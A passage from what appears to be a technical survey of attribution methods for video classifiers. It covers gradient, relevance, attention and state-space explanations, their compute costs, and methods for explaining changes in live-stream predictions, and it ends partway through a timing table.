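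The tests used only 8 frames per clip, and Vasu and colleagues describe the method as unsuitable for longer interactions. For a long recording, an analyst can score segments to find the important stretch and then optimise masks within it. But sampling 8 frames from that stretch gives the classifier a different input from the original, so the masks explain the original decision only approximately, and only if the classifier still gives the same label.

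## Reading attribution from gradients, attention and recurrent state

Mask optimisation takes hundreds of forward passes, each on an altered clip. Most internal methods run the model once, on the original video, and compute the attribution from its gradients, attention weights or recurrent state. They need no fill-in, so they create no false motion. But they don't test how the model behaves when evidence is missing, so each method relies on an assumption about how the internal quantity it uses relates to the output.

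### Activation maps and blurred timing

The last convolutional layer of a 3D network produces one activation map per filter, which records how strongly the filter responded at each place and time. Grad-CAM adds these maps together, giving more weight to filters whose responses raise the class score. Mänttäri and colleagues extend the formula over time:

$$L^c_{ijt} = \sum_k w^c_{kt}\, A^k_{ijt}, \qquad w^c_{kt} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial F^c}{\partial A^k_{ijt}}$$

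Here $A^k_{ijt}$ is the response of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and time step $t$, $F^c$ is the score of class $c$, and $Z$ is a normalising constant. Each weight averages the gradient over all positions at one time step, so a filter can count towards the class at one moment and against it at another. Grad-CAM then sets negative totals to zero and resizes the map to the size of the clip.

The stretching blurs the timing because $t$ counts the last layer's time steps, not frames. Video networks shrink time across their layers, as they do height and width. *SWAG-V* lists the final map sizes of C3D, I3D and R(2+1)D, and all three maps have only two time steps, so each step covers eight frames of a 16-frame clip.

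Suppose a hand lets go of a plate in frame 12 of 16, and the network needs only that frame. The step covering frames 9 to 16 might score 0.8 and the step covering frames 1 to 8 might score 0.2. Linear interpolation turns these scores into a ramp that climbs from frame 5 to frame 12 and levels off at frame 13. The four highest-scoring frames are then 13 to 16, after the plate has left the hand. A release in frame 9 could have produced the same map.

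Mänttäri and colleagues reduced the problem by giving two early layers of I3D smaller strides before training, so the network kept one time step for every two frames instead of one for every eight. An auditor who receives a trained network can't make this change, and should report a Grad-CAM peak as a range of frames.

Saliency Tubes, a method from Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Tubes*, needs no gradients. It weights each activation map by $y_{c,k}$, the weight that connects filter $k$ to class $c$ in the network's final layer, and ignores filters whose weight is below a threshold $\tau$:

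$$\text{tube}_c = \sum_{k:\; y_{c,k} \geq \tau} y_{c,k}\, A^k$$

This works only if a single linear layer follows the convolutions. If the network also averages each map before that layer, Grad-CAM's gradients are these same weights divided by a constant, so the two methods should nearly agree. The two methods had identical insertion and deletion scores in Hartley and colleagues' tests on R(2+1)D.

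The tube also has the same coarse timing as stretched Grad-CAM. In one of Stergiou and colleagues' examples, someone opens a door, and the highlight stays where the door was after the door has left the picture. They take the maps to show that the network follows the area of movement, but the highlight would also linger if a single time step covered frames both with and without the door. Their only evidence is examples like this one, and they do not measure accuracy.

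### Gradients at every pixel

Computing gradients all the way back to the pixels also gives every frame its own scores, without any stretching. But these scores look like noise and change erratically from frame to frame.

SWAG-V averages them within supervoxels. It first computes gradients by guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network. It then clusters pixels by colour, position and gradient, and gives each cluster the average gradient of its pixels. Hartley and colleagues compared the result with other methods on 18,362 Kinetics-400 clips, and measured on UCF101 how often each method failed to locate the person performing the action. These are the results for R(2+1)D:

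| Method | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Location errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.118 | 0.447 | 85.4% |
| Guided backpropagation alone | 0.035 | 0.287 | 90.7% |
| SWAG-V | 0.111 | 0.381 | 70.0% |
| Closeness to the picture's centre | 0.167 | 0.304 | 87.9% |

Guided backpropagation does very well on deletion because it picks out individual pixels, but those pixels are too scattered to support a prediction by themselves, so it scores below the centre of the picture on insertion. SWAG-V is a compromise between scattered pixels and large patches. Hartley and colleagues chose its settings using the insertion and deletion scores of this same network on Kinetics-400, so its results in those two columns are somewhat inflated. SWAG-V also does clearly better on location error, which was measured on another dataset, although it still missed the person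 in most clips.

SWAG-V is better suited to finding where the evidence is than when it appears. It starts with 120 supervoxels for 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, so each supervoxel averages about 1,670 pixels. A cube-shaped supervoxel of that size would be about 12 pixels wide and cover 12 of the 16 frames, all with the same score.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so, like leave-one-out, it misses evidence that is repeated in near-identical frames. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the evidence in two identical frames, and suppose the class score is $\min(1, a + b)$. When both frames are fully visible, $a = b = 1$ and the score is capped at 1. Slightly weakening either frame doesn't change the score, so both gradients are zero.

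Integrated gradients handles this case by starting from a baseline clip $x'$ that contains no evidence, and changing it gradually into the real clip $x$. Each pixel's score is the gradient averaged along the way, multiplied by the pixel's total change:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, both gradients are 1 until the evidence reaches half strength and 0 after that, so each frame gets 0.5. The scores always add up to $s(x) - s(x')$. Implementations approximate the integral with intermediate clips, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass.

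The baseline plays the same role as the empty clip in Shapley values, and video has no neutral choice. The usual baseline is black. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, warn that padding a clip with black frames creates false temporal information because the picture changes suddenly. An entirely black baseline avoids that jump, because all the frames brighten together between the baseline and the real clip. But if the clip shows a ball crossing the picture, a dimmer ball crosses it at full speed in every intermediate clip. No intermediate clip shows the scene without the movement, so the scores can't separate the movement's effect from the scene's. Black pixels also score zero, since they don't differ from the baseline, even if a black object decided the label.

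Using the frozen first frame as the baseline supplies the missing comparison but causes other problems. The background and everything in frame 1 get no credit, because they are identical in the baseline and the clip. Halfway along the path, each later frame shows two half-strength balls, one at the starting position and one at the current position, which are the same ghosts that partial freezing produces. An analyst should therefore report the baseline with the scores, and not trust a frame's rank if it depends on the choice of baseline.

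### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$. If a unit has a relevance of 0.9 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they get 0.6 and 0.3. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, all the way to the pixels, a property called conservation. The simple rule doesn't handle some features of real networks well, and most versions of LRP differ in how they treat those features.

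Excitation backpropagation is a related method that follows only positive connections and treats relevance as a probability. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2017) extended it to recurrent networks. The extended method starts from the chosen class at the last time step and moves back through the recurrent states, passing some probability to the earlier state and some to the current frame at each step. It then normalises the frames' shares over the whole clip, so that each share measures how much a frame mattered relative to the others, and continues through the image network to find the relevant regions in each frame.

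A contrastive version repeats the process with the signs of the final layer's weights reversed, which traces evidence against the class, and subtracts the result. On a surfing clip, the plain version highlights the surfer, but the contrastive version highlights the waves. The waves distinguish surfing from the other classes, so the contrastive map may be more useful for finding shortcuts. However, it scored lower than the plain version (39.1% vs. 61.5%) in a test that counted a map as correct only if its peak fell on the person.

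Bargal and colleagues tested the timing of the contrastive map on THUMOS14, a collection of long videos with marked actions. The map's peak fell inside the action 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.3% for a random moment and 65.8% for the moment when the model was most confident. Combining the map with the model's confidence raised the figure to 77.4%, so the two methods often failed on different actions.

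The method also requires activations that are never negative, so Bargal and colleagues replaced the usual tanh functions in the recurrent network with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They report similar accuracy, but an auditor who makes this change to someone else's network is explaining the modified network rather than the original.

### Separating motion from appearance

A relevance map shows that a region mattered, but not whether its appearance or its movement did. In 2019, Hiley and colleagues tried to separate the two by subtraction. They computed the relevance of a 16-frame clip with deep Taylor decomposition, a form of LRP. Then they repeated each frame 16 times to make a frozen clip and computed its relevance for the same class. A frozen clip contains no movement, so they treated its relevance as spatial, subtracted it from the original relevance, and treated the remainder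 as temporal.

In a clip of pull-ups, the temporal relevance was concentrated in the person's head and body at the top and bottom of the exercise, while the relevance of the bar's metal frame and even a watermark became negative. However, the network didn't recognise pull-ups in any of the four frozen clips shown. It predicted wall push-ups for one, golf swing for another, and clean and jerk for the other two. The spatial maps therefore explain a class that the network didn't predict, although the result looks plausible.

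Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, identified three weaknesses in this method. The negative values show that the method doesn't truly divide the relevance into two parts. The frozen clips are unlike the network's training data, so explanations computed from them may not be faithful. The computation also grows with the number of frames, because each frame needs its own forward and backward pass.

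Their replacement, selective relevance, uses only the original relevance map. It runs a Sobel filter, normally used to find edges in images, along the time axis to find where relevance changes sharply between frames, then keeps the relevance there and discards the rest. They tested it on 1,010 UCF101 videos with C3D, using a threshold of four standard deviations. The share of highlighted pixels that were moving rose from 27.8% to 41.1% for deep Taylor decomposition and from 28.2% to 36.1% for Grad-CAM.

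The filter kept only 10.5% of the deep Taylor relevance and 2.6% of the Grad-CAM relevance, so Hiley and colleagues conclude that the network relied mostly on context. These percentages are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true of C3D, because a lower threshold would have kept more relevance. Grad-CAM's map also had only two time steps, so it could hardly change from frame to frame whatever the network was doing.

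More fundamentally, relevance can move even when the model doesn't use motion. A temporal segment network can't use the order of frames, but if it recognises a ball, its relevance will follow the ball across the picture, and selective relevance will label that as motion. The method finds relevant things that move, but an analyst still has to freeze or reverse the clip to learn whether the model needed the movement.

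### Attention weights

In a transformer, an attention weight in the last layer can't be traced directly to one frame, because tokens in the later layers already contain information from many frames. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path through the layers, then adds up the paths that lead to the same frame. If the output token takes 60% of its content from a token in frame 3, and that token took half of its own content from frame 1, this path adds 30% to frame 1's share. Rollout also allows for the part of each token that passes through a layer unchanged.

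Wang and Liu (2024), in *STAA*, use only the last layer. Their spatio-temporal attention attribution scores frame $t$ by averaging the attention weights $\alpha_t(a, p)$ of its patches $p$ over all attention heads $a$:

$$M_t = \operatorname*{mean}_{a,\,p}\; \alpha_t(a, p)$$

The weights of individual patches give a map for each frame. The raw maps flicker and spread over the whole picture, so an enhanced version sets to zero every patch weight below its frame's mean plus one standard deviation.

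A high attention weight doesn't prove that the model relied on a frame. Attention multiplies each weight by a value vector, which carries the token's content, and the effect on the class score depends on both. Suppose frame 1 has a weight of 0.8 and a value that adds nothing to the class score, while frame 2 has a weight of 0.2 and a value that would add 5 at full weight. Frame 1 contributes 0 and frame 2 contributes 1, yet an attention map gives frame 1 four times the weight. Attention weights also can't be negative, so they never mark evidence against a class. The model uses the same weights for every class, so they can't explain why it chose one label over another.

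Wang and Liu report a faithfulness score of 0.190 for the raw weights and 0.844 for the enhanced version, tested with TimeSformer on 12,000 Kinetics-400 clips. They describe this score as higher when hiding the highlighted regions changes the prediction more. Their printed formula does the reverse:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| f(x_i) - f(x_i \setminus s_i) \big|$$

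Here $N$ is the number of clips, and $x_i \setminus s_i$ is clip $i$ with its highlighted regions hidden. A map that highlights only irrelevant regions would score a perfect 1. If Wang and Liu computed the formula as printed, the raw weights were the better explanation, and thresholding may have raised the score because it left less of the clip to hide. Their other measure is whether the prediction falls further as more of the clip is removed, which tends to happen whatever the order of removal. Neither result establishes that the attention maps show what TimeSformer used. STAA's maps are best used to suggest which frames to test by removal.

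### Unrolling a state-space model

State-space models have no attention weights to read, but their simple update, $h_s = a_s \odot h_{s-1} + b_s$, makes another kind of accounting possible. After three tokens, starting from an empty state,

$$h_3 = b_3 + a_3 \odot b_2 + a_3 \odot a_2 \odot b_1$$

If the tokens add 4, 1 and 2, and every factor is 0.5, the final state is $2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5$. The same expansion works for any length. READ, the method from Trędowicz and colleagues, applies it at the position $s^*$ where the classifier reads VideoMamba's state:

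$$h_{s^*} = \sum_{s} q_s, \qquad q_s = \Big[\prod_{r=s+1}^{s^*} a_r\Big] \odot b_s$$

Each $q_s$ is what token $s$ added, reduced by every later update. The sum is exact when the coefficients are fixed at their values for this clip. But those coefficients depend on the input, so removing a token would also change how much the model keeps of the others. Although READ accounts for the state the model reached, $q_s$ is therefore not the change that removing token $s$ would cause.

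Going from the state to the class score requires an approximation. In each block $\ell$ of the network, a matrix $C$ reads the state, a gate $z$ scales each channel, and a matrix $W$ projects the result into the vector that the blocks pass along. READ measures how far this moves the vector in a direction $g$ that raises the class score, and adds up the blocks:

$$\phi_s = \sum_{\ell} \big\langle g^{(\ell)},\; W^{(\ell)} \big( z^{(\ell)} \odot C^{(\ell)} q^{(\ell)}_s \big) \big\rangle$$

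This is a first-order estimate, because later blocks transform what earlier ones add, and READ treats them as passing it along unchanged.

The classifier rescales the vector to a standard length before scoring it, so a token that only lengthens the vector has no effect on the score and should get no credit. The gradient accounts for this, but it varies as the vector changes, and the first block alone typically moves the vector by 97% of its length. READ therefore computes the direction $g$ by averaging the gradient over the change that each block makes. This resembles integrated gradients but needs no altered clips.

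READ then passes credit back to the tokens that supplied the content, because a small convolution mixes each token with its predecessors before the scan. It keeps only the 96 most influential channels per block and reduces the scores of patches on which the blocks disagree. It scores each frame by averaging the patches and partly correcting for the frame's position. Without this post-processing, the map had better temporal faithfulness than the full method on Something-Something V2 (0.174 against 0.154) but worse on Kinetics-400 (0.128 against 0.144).

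Trędowicz and colleagues also found that the gate largely determines the predicted class. When they processed one clip with the gate values from another, the model predicted the other clip's class in 88% of pairs on Something-Something and 92% on Kinetics-400. When they used the other clip's scan coefficients instead, this happened in at most 2% of pairs. They present this as support for READ, which includes the gate as a fixed multiplier. Because the multiplier is fixed, READ doesn't trace the influence a frame has by changing the gate.

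### Comparing READ with relevance propagation

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) applies relevance propagation to the same family of models. It starts by multiplying each input by its gradient, which conserves relevance in a linear network but not in this one. For example, if the gate multiplies 2 by 3, the output is 6, but each factor times its gradient is also 6, so the relevance doubles to 12. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, which restores the total to 6. It also treats the scan's coefficients as constants, as READ does, along with part of the activation function.

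Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on text and images. Trędowicz and colleagues compared it on video with READ, integrated gradients and Layer-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position by its own gradient. The scores below are insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, so higher is better. They are for VideoMamba-S, the middle of three model sizes. The temporal columns give scores for ranking whole frames, the spatial column for ranking patches within each frame, and the joint column for ranking all patches together.

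| Method | Temporal, Something-Something V2 | Temporal, Kinetics-400 | Temporal, COIN | Spatial, COIN | Joint, COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 0.467 | 0.547 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.564 | 0.610 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0.250 | 0.265 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | −0.032 | −0.032 |

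READ leads clearly in timing on COIN and negligibly on Kinetics-400. MambaLRP does better on Something-Something, where order matters most, and leads on the spatial and joint measures on all three datasets. With the smallest model, MambaLRP also leads in timing on COIN and Kinetics-400. READ needs no backward pass and can run in far less memory, but the evidence doesn't show that it is more faithful overall.

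READ outperforms MambaLRP more consistently on COIN's annotated steps. READ's highest-scoring frame fell inside the step in 53–59% of clips, depending on model size, compared with 47–50% for MambaLRP, which is about what a random choice would achieve. READ also placed about 60% of its positive relevance inside the step, compared with 50% for an even spread. READ therefore does better than chance, but only slightly, and a single peak from either method is poor evidence of when a step happened.

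### Why the first frame so often ranks highest

VideoMamba's backward scan ends with the first frame, so that frame's content decays least. Suppose the state loses 10% of its content with each frame. At the end of the scan, the content of frame 0 is almost intact, while that of frame 15 has shrunk to $0.9^{15}$, or 21% of its original strength. Even if all 16 frames were identical, a method that measures the size of each contribution would score frame 0 about five times as high as frame 15.

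Trędowicz and colleagues counted how often frame 0 got the highest score, using 300 clips per dataset and VideoMamba-S:

| Dataset | Chance | Layer-CAM | MambaLRP | Integrated gradients | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 6.2% | 86.7% | 67.0% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Something-Something V2 | 6.2% | 89.3% | 35.7% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| COIN | 3.1% | 71.7% | 12.7% | 9.0% | 3.7% |

They attribute READ's lower figures to its signs. Decay shrinks evidence for and against the class alike, so the two can still cancel in an early frame. Tests on clips of pure noise, which contain no event to find, support this explanation. On a Something-Something model, MambaLRP's scores fell steadily from the first frame to the last, with a correlation of −0.72 between score and frame number. READ's correlation was 0.07, about the same as for random scores. On Kinetics-400, the correlations were −0.51 for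 MambaLRP and −0.29 for READ, so READ reduced the bias there without removing it.

The noise test shows that position affects the scores, but not that the scores misrepresent the model. The decay is part of how VideoMamba works, and the model may give more weight to the first frame. On Kinetics-400, MambaLRP picked frame 0 more than twice as often as READ, yet the two methods had almost the same temporal faithfulness. If all of MambaLRP's choices of frame 0 had been mistakes, the gap in faithfulness would probably be larger. READ's correction for position could also hide a real preference in the model for early frames.

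An auditor can start the clip a few frames later, so that different content occupies frame 0. If the top attribution score stays on frame 0, position is probably driving it. The auditor can then replace the first few frames with a copy of the frame that follows them, and compare the drop in the target score with the drop from freezing the last few frames. Neither replacement adds an abrupt change between frames. If replacing the opening lowers the target score more across many clips and starting points, the model itself gives that position more weight; otherwise, the bias comes from the attribution method.

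## Computing cost and explanation on a live stream

Most attribution methods spend nearly all their time running the model, so the number of forward passes gives a first estimate of how long an explanation takes. Trędowicz and colleagues timed one forward pass of VideoMamba-M, the largest of their three state-space models, at 37 ms on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The table uses that figure to estimate how long the removal methods take, assuming the altered clips run one after another.

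| Method | Forward passes | Time at 37 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 8 segments | 9 | 0.3 s |
| Leave-one-out, 16 frames | 17 | 0.6 s |
| Exact Shapley values, 5 keyframe groups | 32 | 1.2 s |
| Hiding 196 tubes, one at a time | 197 | 7.3 s |
| Exact Shapley values, 8 segments | 256 | 9.5 s |
| LIME or kernel SHAP, 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 37 s |
| Exact Shapley values, 16 frames | 65,536 | 40 minutes |

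An extra part adds one pass to leave-one-out but doubles the work for exact Shapley values. Keyframe groups avoid most of that growth, though the 1.2 seconds doesn't include the time needed to find them. Wijayasingha's procedure tries adding each frame after the first to the current group, testing two candidate stand-ins each time. For 16 frames, that takes 30 passes plus one for the original clip, or another 1.1 seconds. Some clips also have many more than five groups. With the stricter threshold, the average on Something-Something V2 was about 12, and 12 groups need 4,096 passes, or two and a half minutes.

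For long clips, only sampling is practical. Price and Damen estimate that the exact calculation for a 49-frame video needs $10^{14}$ model evaluations, which would take over 100,000 years at 37 ms each. Their sampling algorithm needs 49,000 evaluations, which would take half an hour at the same speed. That count seems to cover a single round of sampling, with at most 1,024 frame selections for each of the 49 sizes. The scores they plot come from four rounds, averaged over ten runs, so reproducing them would take about 40 times as many evaluations.

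These methods run much faster than their pass counts suggest, because each evaluation reruns only the small networks that combine the frames. Pass counts are therefore comparable only between methods that rerun the same part of the model.

### Backward passes, memory and batching

Each step of mask optimisation needs both a forward and a backward pass. Vasu and colleagues report that their factored masks took 11.7 seconds per clip, with 8 frames, 500 steps and the TSM classifier. STEP took 11.4 seconds and extremal perturbation 10.3, so the second mask adds little time. Clips from Something-Something V2 took 18.1 seconds. Raising the resolution from 224 to 512 pixels a side made the search about seven times slower and quadrupled its peak memory.

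Optimising eight clips together cut the average time to about 2 seconds per clip. This helps an auditor with thousands of clips, but not an operator waiting for one, because all eight masks finish together after about 14 seconds.

Internal methods are faster, but their memory use varies widely. These are the totals that Trędowicz and colleagues measured for one attribution map on VideoMamba-M, including the model's own forward pass:

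| Method | Passes (forward + backward) | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1 + 0 | 37 ms | 0.51 GB |
| READ | 1 + 0 | 162 ms | 3.97 GB |
| READ, block by block | 1 + 0 | 209 ms | 0.57 GB |
| MambaLRP, rewritten | 1 + 1 | 180 ms | 7.52 GB |
| MambaLRP, as released | 1 + 1 | 19,844 ms | 6.59 GB |
| Layer-CAM | 1 + 1 | 231 ms | 6.17 GB |
| Integrated gradients | 16 + 16 | 2,054 ms | 5.98 GB |

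The times above come from the full cost table in the READ article. The article's text gives shorter times for VideoMamba-M: 88 ms for READ, 125 ms for Layer-CAM and 0.99 seconds for integrated gradients. The table lists these figures under the smaller VideoMamba-S, so the text appears to name the wrong model.

READ runs the model only once but takes more than four times as long as a plain forward pass, because it also computes every token's contribution in every block. The way a method is programmed affects its running time even more. The released version of MambaLRP steps through the tokens in a Python loop. Trędowicz and colleagues rewrote it to use the same optimised scan routine as the model, which made it 110 times faster and left the maps practically unchanged.

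A backward pass needs the activations from every block, so they all have to stay in memory. READ can instead score one block at a time, adding each result to a running total and discarding that block's data before moving on. This version adds only 0.06 GB to the model's own memory use and produces an identical map. The small memory requirement could determine whether an explanation can run on a small computer beside a camera. Trędowicz and colleagues call this version "streaming", which refers to processing the network block by block rather than to processing live video.

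We can also use the table to estimate the running time of methods that weren't timed. Integrated gradients used 16 pairs of forward and backward passes, so each pair took about 128 ms. At that rate, a 500-step mask search on VideoMamba-M would take about 64 seconds.

### What a stream changes

A streaming model has only past frames, so an explanation cannot use later frames to replace the newest ones. This rules out interpolating across them or filling the gap by repeating a later frame.

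Some streaming systems run a clip model repeatedly on a sliding window, such as the latest 16 frames. At each step, a new frame enters, the oldest one leaves and all the others move one place. An alarm score can therefore rise even when nothing has happened in front of the camera. For example, if the oldest frame showed a guard beside an open door and was lowering the score, the score may rise when that frame leaves the window.

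Other systems process each frame once and carry the past in a state. In a state-space model that updates its state by $h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + b_t$, the change at each step is

$$h_t - h_{t-1} = b_t - (1 - a_t) \odot h_{t-1}$$

The first term is what the new frame adds, and the second is what the model forgets. Suppose the state is 4. If the model keeps half of it and the new frame adds 1, the state falls to 3, a gain of 1 and a loss of 2. An explanation based only on the new frame would give this change the wrong sign.

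READ's expansion suggests a way to keep track of older frames. The system could store one contribution for each recent stretch of, say, ten seconds of video, and multiply all the stored contributions by $a_t$ at every update. This would need memory for one extra copy of the state per stretch, but it would not need the old frames. However, Trędowicz and colleagues tested READ only on clip classifiers that use the state at the end of a backward scan. A live model cannot run a backward scan, so a forward version would need its own tests.

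Streaming transformers usually keep a cache of the vectors they computed for earlier frames. Deleting one frame's entries from the cache takes little compute, but it is not an adequate removal test, because the model computed later entries while the deleted ones were still present, and those later entries may carry some of the same information. A proper test has to restart the model from a point before the frame, replace the frame and run forward again. For a frame from an hour ago, at four frames a second and 37 ms per update, that takes about nine minutes.

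### Explaining why the output changed

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Delta-XAI* that people who watch a live prediction usually care more about how it changes than about its level. They give the example of a system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In their conference slides, a patient at 75% risk is improving if the previous figure was 90% and deteriorating if it was 50%. An explanation of the 75% alone may highlight the same measurements in both cases.

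Prediction-change attribution takes the difference between two outputs as its target score. If $s_t$ is the output at time $t$, it assigns each frame in either window a score $\phi_i$, ideally so that

$$s_{t_2} - s_{t_1} = \sum_i \phi_i$$

Researchers studied this question before Delta-XAI. Wang's MIT thesis, *Why did the prediction change?*, proposed explanations based on changes in the input values. *DeltaSHAP*, an earlier method by four members of the Delta-XAI team, adapted Shapley values to explain changes in a hospital patient's predicted risk.

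Delta-XAI makes existing methods usable for this purpose. Kim and colleagues wrap the model $f$ in a new function that takes all the data from both windows and returns the difference between the two outputs:

$$g(x_{t_1-W+1}, \dots, x_{t_2}) = f(x_{t_2-W+1}, \dots, x_{t_2}) - f(x_{t_1-W+1}, \dots, x_{t_1})$$

$W$ is the length of the window. An attribution method can then explain $g$ as if it were an ordinary model. Of the 14 methods tested, ten worked without changes and four needed small ones. The two windows have to overlap. By default, the target is the class whose probability rose most, even if another class still has a higher probability.

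Methods such as Shapley values and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline don't need the wrapper. The analyst can explain each output separately and subtract the scores, as long as frames are matched by clock time and not by their position in the window. Suppose a model detects abandoned bags in a camera feed using a four-frame window. In frame 4 a man puts down a bag, and in frame 5 he walks away.

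| Frame | Contribution to the earlier score | Contribution to the later score | Contribution to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | (left the window) | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 5 | (not yet seen) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Total** | **0.30** | **0.80** | **0.50** |

An ordinary explanation of the later score ranks frame 4 first, but frame 5 contributed most to the change. Half of the rise still comes from frame 4, whose meaning changed once the man had left. Kim and colleagues call this a delayed effect and prove that the three kinds of contribution (new data, delayed effects and data leaving the window) add up exactly to the change in output.

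Subtraction fails for methods that search for a mask, because each search can reach a different solution. Kim and colleagues tested this with Dynamask, a mask method for sensor data. When they removed the highest-ranked points, the resulting changes in $g$ totalled 0.14 thousandths for subtracted masks and 11.72 thousandths for a single mask fitted to $g$.

### SWING, step by step

Kim and colleagues also propose a method of their own, shifted window integrated gradients (SWING). Instead of an empty baseline, it starts from what the model saw a moment earlier, which keeps the path closer to real data:

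1. Take the two windows whose outputs differ, ending at $t_1$ and $t_2$. For each one, use the window that ended one step earlier as a baseline.
2. Connect both baselines to both windows, which gives four paths.
3. Move along each path through the real windows in between, blending from one to the next.
4. Compute integrated gradients along each path.
5. Average the two results for the later window, average the two for the earlier window, and subtract.

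For example, three successive windows might have alarm scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. To explain the last rise, of 0.5, we use two baselines, with scores of 0.2 and 0.3. The paths from these baselines to the latest window account for rises of 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.55. The paths to the previous window account for rises of 0.1 and 0, which average 0.05. The difference between the averages is 0.5, the rise we wanted to explain. The baseline scores cancel because both windows use the same two baselines.

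On video, this would avoid the black baseline but still involve blending. Halfway between two windows, a ball that moves 10 pixels per frame appears as two half-strength balls 10 pixels apart. That is closer to a normal clip than a picture with two balls on opposite sides, but fast movement would still leave ghost images.

The method also gives no credit to anything that stays still, because its pixels don't change along the path. Suppose an alarm score rises because someone approaches a parked van. The person's pixels can receive credit but the van's cannot, even if the score would not have risen for the same person in an empty street. This is suitable for explaining which changes moved the score, but an operator may take it to mean that the van was irrelevant. The same property is useful when a camera drops a frame and the system repeats the last one, because the copy adds no change.

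### How well SWING has done

The main test used hospital records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays. A recurrent network took 48 hours of measurements as input and predicted whether the patient would die within the next 24 hours. Kim and colleagues removed either the 50 points that each method ranked highest or the 50 it ranked lowest. They replaced each removed point with the previous value, the sensor equivalent of past freezing. They had found that this disturbed the data far less than substituting zeros or averages.

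| Method | Change in $g$ from removing the top 50 points (higher is better) | Change from removing the bottom 50 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.9 | 17.8 |
| WinIT | 19.6 | 29.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.4 | 33.6 |
| LIME | 2.3 | 32.5 |

WinIT is a removal method designed for time series. SWING clearly performed best when the two outputs were one step apart. When they were 24 steps apart, a version without SWING's past baseline and stepwise path had a larger effect on the top points (45.8 against 41.1), but SWING was still much better on the bottom points.

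The test probably favours SWING, because it removes a point by resetting it to its previous value, and SWING scores a point partly by how far it has moved from that value. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) used a different fill-in and got a different ranking of the methods. It replaced the highest-ranked points with the training average in both windows and measured how much this shrank the difference between the outputs. On 50 cases of simulated temperature data, SWING scored −0.015, so on average the replacement made the difference slightly larger. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.024 and kernel SHAP scored 0.026.

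That test is also biased, because the version of integrated gradients that did well uses the test's average as its baseline. Rajkumar and colleagues also set a "retrospective lag" of five observations. If this is the distance to the baseline window, it differs from the single step that worked best in Delta-XAI. Together, the two studies suggest that a method does well when the test removes evidence the way the method assumes, but they don't settle which method an operator should trust.

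Neither study used video. Kim and colleagues ran tests on clinical records, synthetic series and data from body-worn sensors. The sensor data, which record people walking, sitting or falling, are the closest to action recognition. Rajkumar and colleagues used measurements from computer servers. These results therefore don't show whether SWING's maps would be accurate for a live action detector, a video-language model or a state-space video model.

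On the hospital data, SWING took 0.35 seconds and used 448 MB per explanation. With the standard 50 points on each of four paths, it needs about 200 pairs of forward and backward passes, which would take an estimated 26 seconds on VideoMamba-M.

Much of that work is unnecessary for successive outputs. One of the four paths has zero length, and the longest consists of the other two joined together. The earlier of those two was already part of the previous explanation. A system that explains the same alarm score at every step could store the result for that earlier path and compute only one new stretch of 50 points, in about 6 seconds. Kim and colleagues report stable results with as few as 10 points, which would reduce the time to 1.3 seconds if the finding carries over to video.

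### Deciding when to compute a new explanation

*AdaptiveDeltaXAI* leaves SWING as it is and runs it less often. Between runs, it shows the latest map with the label "cached event context", so that nobody mistakes it for an explanation of the current change. The system tracks a running average of the score, $\mu$, and a running average of how far the score strays from it, $\hat\sigma$:

$$r_t = |s_t - \mu_{t-1}|, \qquad \mu_t = (1-\alpha)\mu_{t-1} + \alpha s_t, \qquad \hat\sigma_t = (1-\alpha)\hat\sigma_{t-1} + \alpha r_t$$

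The method computes a new explanation map when $r_t$, the score's distance from its average, exceeds $k\,\hat\sigma_{t-1}$, where $\hat\sigma_{t-1}$ is the usual deviation. For the temperature data, $\alpha$ was 0.05 and $k$ was 2.5. If the average score is 0.10 and the usual deviation is 0.02, the limit is 0.05, so a score of 0.13 keeps the old map and a score of 0.30 triggers a new one. The method also computes a new map when the inputs change unusually or the current map has been displayed for 60 steps. An old map fades by 3% per step.

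Rajkumar and colleagues simulated 48 hours of server readings at ten-second intervals. The system computed a new explanation at 8.1% of steps for temperature and 4.6% for power. They measured the time on a Tesla T4, an older data-centre card, over a shorter run of 101 steps in which 17 triggered a refresh:

| | Refresh every step | Refresh when needed |
|---|---|---|
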